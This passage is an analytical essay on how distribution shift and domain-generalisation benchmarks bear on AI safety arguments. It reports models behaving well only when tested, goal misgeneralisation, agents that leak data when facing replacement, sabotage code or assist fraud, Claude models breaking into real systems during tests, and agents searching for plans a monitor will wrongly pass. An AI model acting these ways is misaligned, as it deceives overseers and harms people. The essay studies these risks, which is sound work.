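This is a test of reliability, and only indirectly of covariate shift. It has no training domain to compare with, so nobody can calculate a drop in accuracy or a gap to an oracle. A model that fails may have been trained on thousands of similar pictures. The fall from about 97% to 86% could also occur without any shift, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four tries in a row right only 89% of the time, even if all four are the same question. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of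 easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once.

The variants could still provide useful evidence. The correct answer depends only on the question and picture, so changing the objects or layout changes the input but not the rule that determines the label. If models often failed on a variant despite answering an equally difficult original correctly every time, that would be a small-scale failure under covariate shift. The 86% figure doesn't show whether this happens, because it also includes models that give different answers to the identical question.

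## What follows for arguments about AI safety?

Many plans for making AI systems safe include a learned judgement that has to stay accurate on inputs unlike its training data. The judgement may come from a separate classifier, such as a probe that flags requests for help with cyberattacks, or from a model that scores another system's answers during training. It may also come from the system itself, which has to recognise that an action would harm someone. Developers can train these judgements only on cases that people can check, but often need them most in cases that nobody has checked or foreseen. *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (Krueger, 2021) connects poor generalisation to alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the aims its developers intend.

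Correct training labels do not by themselves determine what a system learns to predict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns to assess computer code from an engineer whose training labels are all correct. The system could learn to predict the correct label or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code designed to fool the engineer. The example has the same structure as the impossibility theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, in which two rules agree on every source point and disagree on the target.

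*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a more general version. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding afterwards, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe training example is also saferous, so a model could learn to be saferous instead of safe. That possibility alone proves little, since a network could equally learn "coyote until next January, then dog", and networks do not seem to learn such rules. It becomes a practical worry when E is something that training makes useful for the model to track, such as whether anyone is testing it.

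Safety arguments also set a higher standard than the benchmarks do. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the most fundamental problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". If a system has 500 opportunities to do something catastrophic and independently declines each one with 99% probability, the chance that it declines them all is about 0.7%, although 99% would be an excellent score on any dataset in DomainBed. But *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that the system only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it meets. Odd behaviour on a strange input doesn't matter much if the system has no harmful option there.

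### Causal confusion and scaling

In 2022, alignment researchers debated whether larger models would stop relying on spurious features. Some argued that training ever larger models on static data may leave them causally confused, meaning wrong about what causes what. If the data leave out a relevant variable, like the weather in the ice cream example, more data of the same kind will not remove the error. Text leaves out a great deal, so a model trained in the ordinary way will learn any correlation that lowers the loss.

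The confusion does more damage when people use a predictor to make decisions. In the sunnier town of that example, 76% of people in shorts buy an ice cream. Suppose only 34% of other people do, and the weather explains the whole difference. A program that only predicts sales can safely use this difference as long as the climate stays the same. A program meant to raise sales might hand out shorts, but sales would not change.

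A model that acts also changes its own inputs. If a language model makes a mistake early in an answer, it continues from its own text much as if an expert had written it, so further mistakes become more likely. The proponents therefore expected a shift as soon as a model trained on static data began to act. They saw causal confusion as a safety problem because they thought it was likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts, but less likely to stop them from becoming highly competent. They did not expect domain generalisation methods to solve it, because those methods need domain labels and may not work well anyway.

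One critic replied that models can learn about causality from text. The training data contain statistics textbooks and plain facts, such as that the moon causes tides, and people also learn most of their science from books rather than their own experiments. The proponents thought models would plausibly learn some causal reasoning this way, but doubted that it would be robust. They compared it to doing well on a set of mathematics problems without being able to do mathematics reliably. That comparison now favours the critic, because language models can solve research problems in mathematics. The proponents also questioned whether a model that can state a causal fact uses it in its internal reasoning, and success at mathematics does not settle that.

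Another critic suggested that a neural network could infer the missing variable, for example from the fact that shorts, sunscreen and ice cream tend to go together. The reply was that the network could never identify the right hidden variable without domain labels or experiments. That claim seems too strong for prediction, where the network only needs some input that tracks the weather, and a long document usually contains clues to the place and season. The claim is more convincing for decisions, which depend on knowing the cause.

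Errors might also disappear once a model learned from the results of its own actions. The proponents replied that further training with the same kind of objective might simply replace old spurious correlations with new ones. Training during real use would be better, but a sudden shift could cause a disaster before the model had learned from it. They thought the most important and least certain question in the debate was whether fine-tuning can repair a pretrained model.

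Experiments suggest that retraining can sometimes repair an image classifier's failures. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer repaired most of the failure, but only with examples in which the bird and the background pointed to different classes. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards, so the premise that training data is static holds only for the first stage of training.

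The last objection was that such failures concern capability more than alignment. A superintelligent system would make some mistakes about causes, but it is more likely to be dangerous for other reasons. The proponents largely accepted this. They claimed that scaling up static training might not produce a superintelligent system at all, and that such a system would almost by definition not be causally confused. The argument is therefore mainly about the limits of static training, and about the systems that people use in the meantime.

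### Misjudging an input or pursuing the wrong goal

A system can fail on a new input because it misjudges the situation, or because it understands the situation well enough but pursues the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the second kind of failure "goal misgeneralisation" and defines it as competently pursuing an unintended goal on unfamiliar inputs.

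The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that when researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys later collected every key even when half the keys were useless.

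These are arguably cases of covariate shift, because the correct rule, "get the coin", is the same in both sets of levels and only the layout changes. Image classifiers can fail for the same reason, since an animal and its background can coincide in training just as the coin and the end of the level did. Benchmarks with spurious features can therefore help show when training data will fail to separate the intended goal from a substitute.

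Domain generalisation tests are much less informative about what a system does after it fails. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* counts a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent remains robustly capable of pursuing some other goal. A similar test can be applied to classifiers. On Coloured MNIST, a network that always follows colour gets 10% of the test labels right but would score 100% if the task were to name the colour, so it looks competent at the wrong task. A network that gets 9% on low-contrast photographs is probably not doing any other useful task well. But even the colour network only outputs a label. It doesn't have to plan, avoid obstacles or respond to setbacks, so its score cannot show whether an agent's ability to do those things would survive the shift.

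The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better perception would help an agent that had failed to see the coin, but it would only help an agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level get there faster. *My understanding of the alignment problem* gives an example with higher stakes, a model that continues to maximise a company's profit during a national emergency, even though it may have correctly identified the emergency.

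Real failures can combine misclassification with misaligned behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A classification benchmark could in principle measure the models' mistake about where they were. Anthropic still considered the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A score for telling real systems from simulated ones would not measure that recklessness.

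### Does competence generalise further than good behaviour?

Nate Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's capabilities begin to generalise very widely while its alignment does not. One argument for this view is that general competence helps with almost any training task, so a model may become more capable even if an engineer rewards slightly the wrong thing. However, it may also learn slightly the wrong goal.

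A second argument is that a model's factual mistakes get corrected when it acts on them. Suppose a model has learned to start the answer to every logarithm problem with the digit 2. When it uses such an answer to design a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent, and a capable model will look for the error. But if training meant to make a model kind has also taught it to make people dependent on it, no calculation will fail as a result. If the model examines this tendency, it will judge it by the values it already has, so it may see nothing to correct.

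Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, give a mathematical reason that does not depend on goals. They studied systems that control a process, with and without a requirement to withstand disturbances. In many cases, the same change in the task changes the best controller more when this safety requirement applies. If the controller can change twice as much, training tasks may need to be half as far apart to give the same guarantee about the tasks in between. The proof covers linear systems, so it supports the view but does not show how large the effect is in language models.

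People can often apply their values to a new situation as soon as they understand it, without having practised, which gives the opposite view some support. *Broadening the training set for alignment* accepts that this is true of some people in some situations. The second argument is also weaker if a model has learned to care about what its developers intended, because the model would then have a reason to correct its other values. Developers would still have to instil that concern first.

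Recent experiments with language models give mixed results. Several use a test in which the model runs a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and has a chance to do harm, such as leaking data. Anthropic found that fine-tuning on simple one-reply conversations could improve behaviour in this much more complex setting if the model had first been trained on documents about its intended values. *SIGMA* (2026) also reports safer behaviour in multi-step tasks after training only on one-reply conversations. But with only one of the method's two reward signals, the model improved on one test of agents and not on another. With only the other signal, harmful behaviour on the first test rose above its original level.

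OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result. Before the usual fine-tuning, researchers trained models on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The choice of documents affected results on tests close to the documents. On chat tests, both sets had much the same effect, and on tests of agents neither had a detectable effect. In a different experiment, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into ordinary reinforcement learning and found improvements on tests increasingly far from the training data.

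Work that Anthropic published in May 2026 helps explain why a single test can mislead. Training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to the email test reduced bad behaviour on that test, but not on separate automated audits. In domain generalisation terms, the training data was close to the test domain, so a good score on the test was no longer evidence about other domains. Documents about the model's principles and stories about admirable AI systems improved its behaviour more widely, even though they looked nothing like the test.

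That last result would be surprising if generalisation depended only on how similar the inputs are. Owain Evans, whose views Qureshi summarises, thinks fine-tuning sometimes changes the character a model is playing. If so, a story might affect behaviour in an office because the same character appears in both. Such a change can also do harm, since examples that each look innocent may together suggest a bad character. This has no close parallel in photographs from three cameras, so the results for image classifiers may be a poor guide to how far such changes spread.

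### Unexplained generalisation and broader training data

Some people in the alignment debate warn that many safety proposals include a step where the system must generalise to unfamiliar cases, with no reason given why it would. For example, developers might train a model to explain another model's internal activity, using only questions whose answers they already know, and then rely on its explanations where they don't. Those who give this warning want proposers to avoid such a step, argue that it is smaller than in rival proposals, or test it thoroughly.

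This demand is reasonable, and domain generalisation supports it. Most of the specialised methods had a plausible rationale, but hardly any beat ordinary training when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested them under the same conditions. Still, the demand would go too far if it ruled out every proposal with an unexplained step. Nobody can fully explain why training on next-word prediction generalises as well as it does, yet it clearly works.

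*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes making the step smaller by training on more kinds of decision and in more varied contexts. It compares the problem to recognising forks. A network trained on forks with three, four and five tines may misclassify one with two, and the obvious remedy is to add two-tined forks to the training set. The equivalent for a language model would be to train directly on high-stakes decisions, such as how to respond when a user argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control.

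The results for images are encouraging. Adding drawings to CLIP's training data raised its accuracy on drawings far more than adding photographs did, and on the kitchen videos a second training domain helped more than the best specialised method. However, nobody knows how to describe the range of inputs that a language model has learned to handle, whereas a new camera or drawing style is easy to name. A reply to the proposal raises this problem and adds that coverage becomes very thin when inputs can vary in many ways. If they vary along ten independent dimensions, doubling the range of each takes 1,024 times as many examples to keep the same density.

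A model may also be able to tell that an emergency is invented. According to another reply, Anthropic had tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became better at noticing when it was being evaluated. If every high-stakes decision in training looks like a test, the rules "behave well" and "behave well only in tests" fit the data equally well. More scenarios would help only if some of them lacked the signs of a test, just as the Waterbirds dataset needs some waterbirds on land.

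### Caution on unfamiliar inputs

If developers cannot cover every situation, a system could recognise when it is in an unfamiliar one and stop or ask for help. For example, a robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty table might find a vase in its way. Its training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the robot cannot work out which is right from that data, but it can find out by asking its owner.

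Benjamin Plaut and colleagues have proved that this can work in principle. Their algorithm asks a mentor for help when needed, and over time its performance approaches the mentor's while the rate of questions falls to zero. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes a related approach, assigning a negative value to novelty. It also argues that in a fully general environment no agent can guarantee safety without some outside guidance.

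In practice, it is hard to recognise which inputs are unfamiliar in a way that matters. When Tu Trinh and colleagues tried this on CoinRun, sophisticated methods for detecting unusual inputs did worse than the simple rule of asking for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. A coin in a new place produces an image made entirely of familiar parts, so a detector that looks for strange images has little to detect. Teterwak and colleagues similarly found that visual similarity to the pretraining data was a weak guide to CLIP's accuracy.

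False alarms are another problem. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of a million routine requests a day will send 10,000 to human reviewers. Caution can have little effect on helpfulness, though. Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues told language model agents that they could quit, and should quit if they could not rule out harmful consequences. Safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. These measures would not restrain a system that hides its uncertainty on purpose, so the approach is more useful for training a system to be cautious than for catching one that is already deceptive.

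A critic of *My understanding of the alignment problem* questioned whether distribution shift is a useful way to describe the danger, since everything in the real world shifts all the time. The critic added that a model might also become dangerous in an unchanged environment, by becoming clever enough to see an option it had missed. The author replied that harmful behaviour usually either went unnoticed in training or comes from a situation too unlike the training data, though other kinds of failure are possible. The critic answered that almost any catastrophe would count as distribution shift under this definition.

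The benchmarks partly support the critic. In the study of Gemini, a change of product hardly affected the attention probe, but the probe missed most attacks in long prompts. We can therefore predict very little from the fact that inputs will change. Anyone making an argument about safety has to identify which change would cause the failure and explain why the training data do not rule it out.

### From image classifiers to more capable systems

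Benchmark failures may exaggerate the danger from stronger systems. A typical network in DomainBed learns from three or four domains, has no description of the new one and has to answer at once. A modern language model has been trained on text about a very wide range of situations, can use the context to work out what situation it is in, and can check its answer or ask a question. The gap on TerraIncognita is also partly an artefact of how people take and divide the photographs. A ResNet-50's difficulty recognising coyotes therefore doesn't show that a far more capable model will misunderstand an unfamiliar request.

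Domain generalisation benchmarks may also understate the risk. An agent that searches for a plan its monitor will accept is selecting for the monitor's mistakes, whereas nobody chose the photographs at camera-trap location L46 because a classifier would get them wrong. If the monitor passes 1% of harmful plans and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 such plans gets through is about 95%. This shift is closer to the adversarial kind than to a change of camera, so a high score under natural shift offers little protection.

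Recent gains in capability show that neural networks can be competent well beyond their training examples, which weakens any argument that they cannot generalise. These gains are weaker evidence about whether a system will use its competence as intended. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experimental scenarios, so greater capability has not eliminated such behaviour. These case studies do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

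*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) compares testing a language model to testing a car. A few tests are enough to show that a car is safe, because it will behave much the same on other roads. Nobody can yet assume this of a language model. A developer who relies on good behaviour in chat tests therefore needs separate evidence that this behaviour carries over to the tasks the model will perform.
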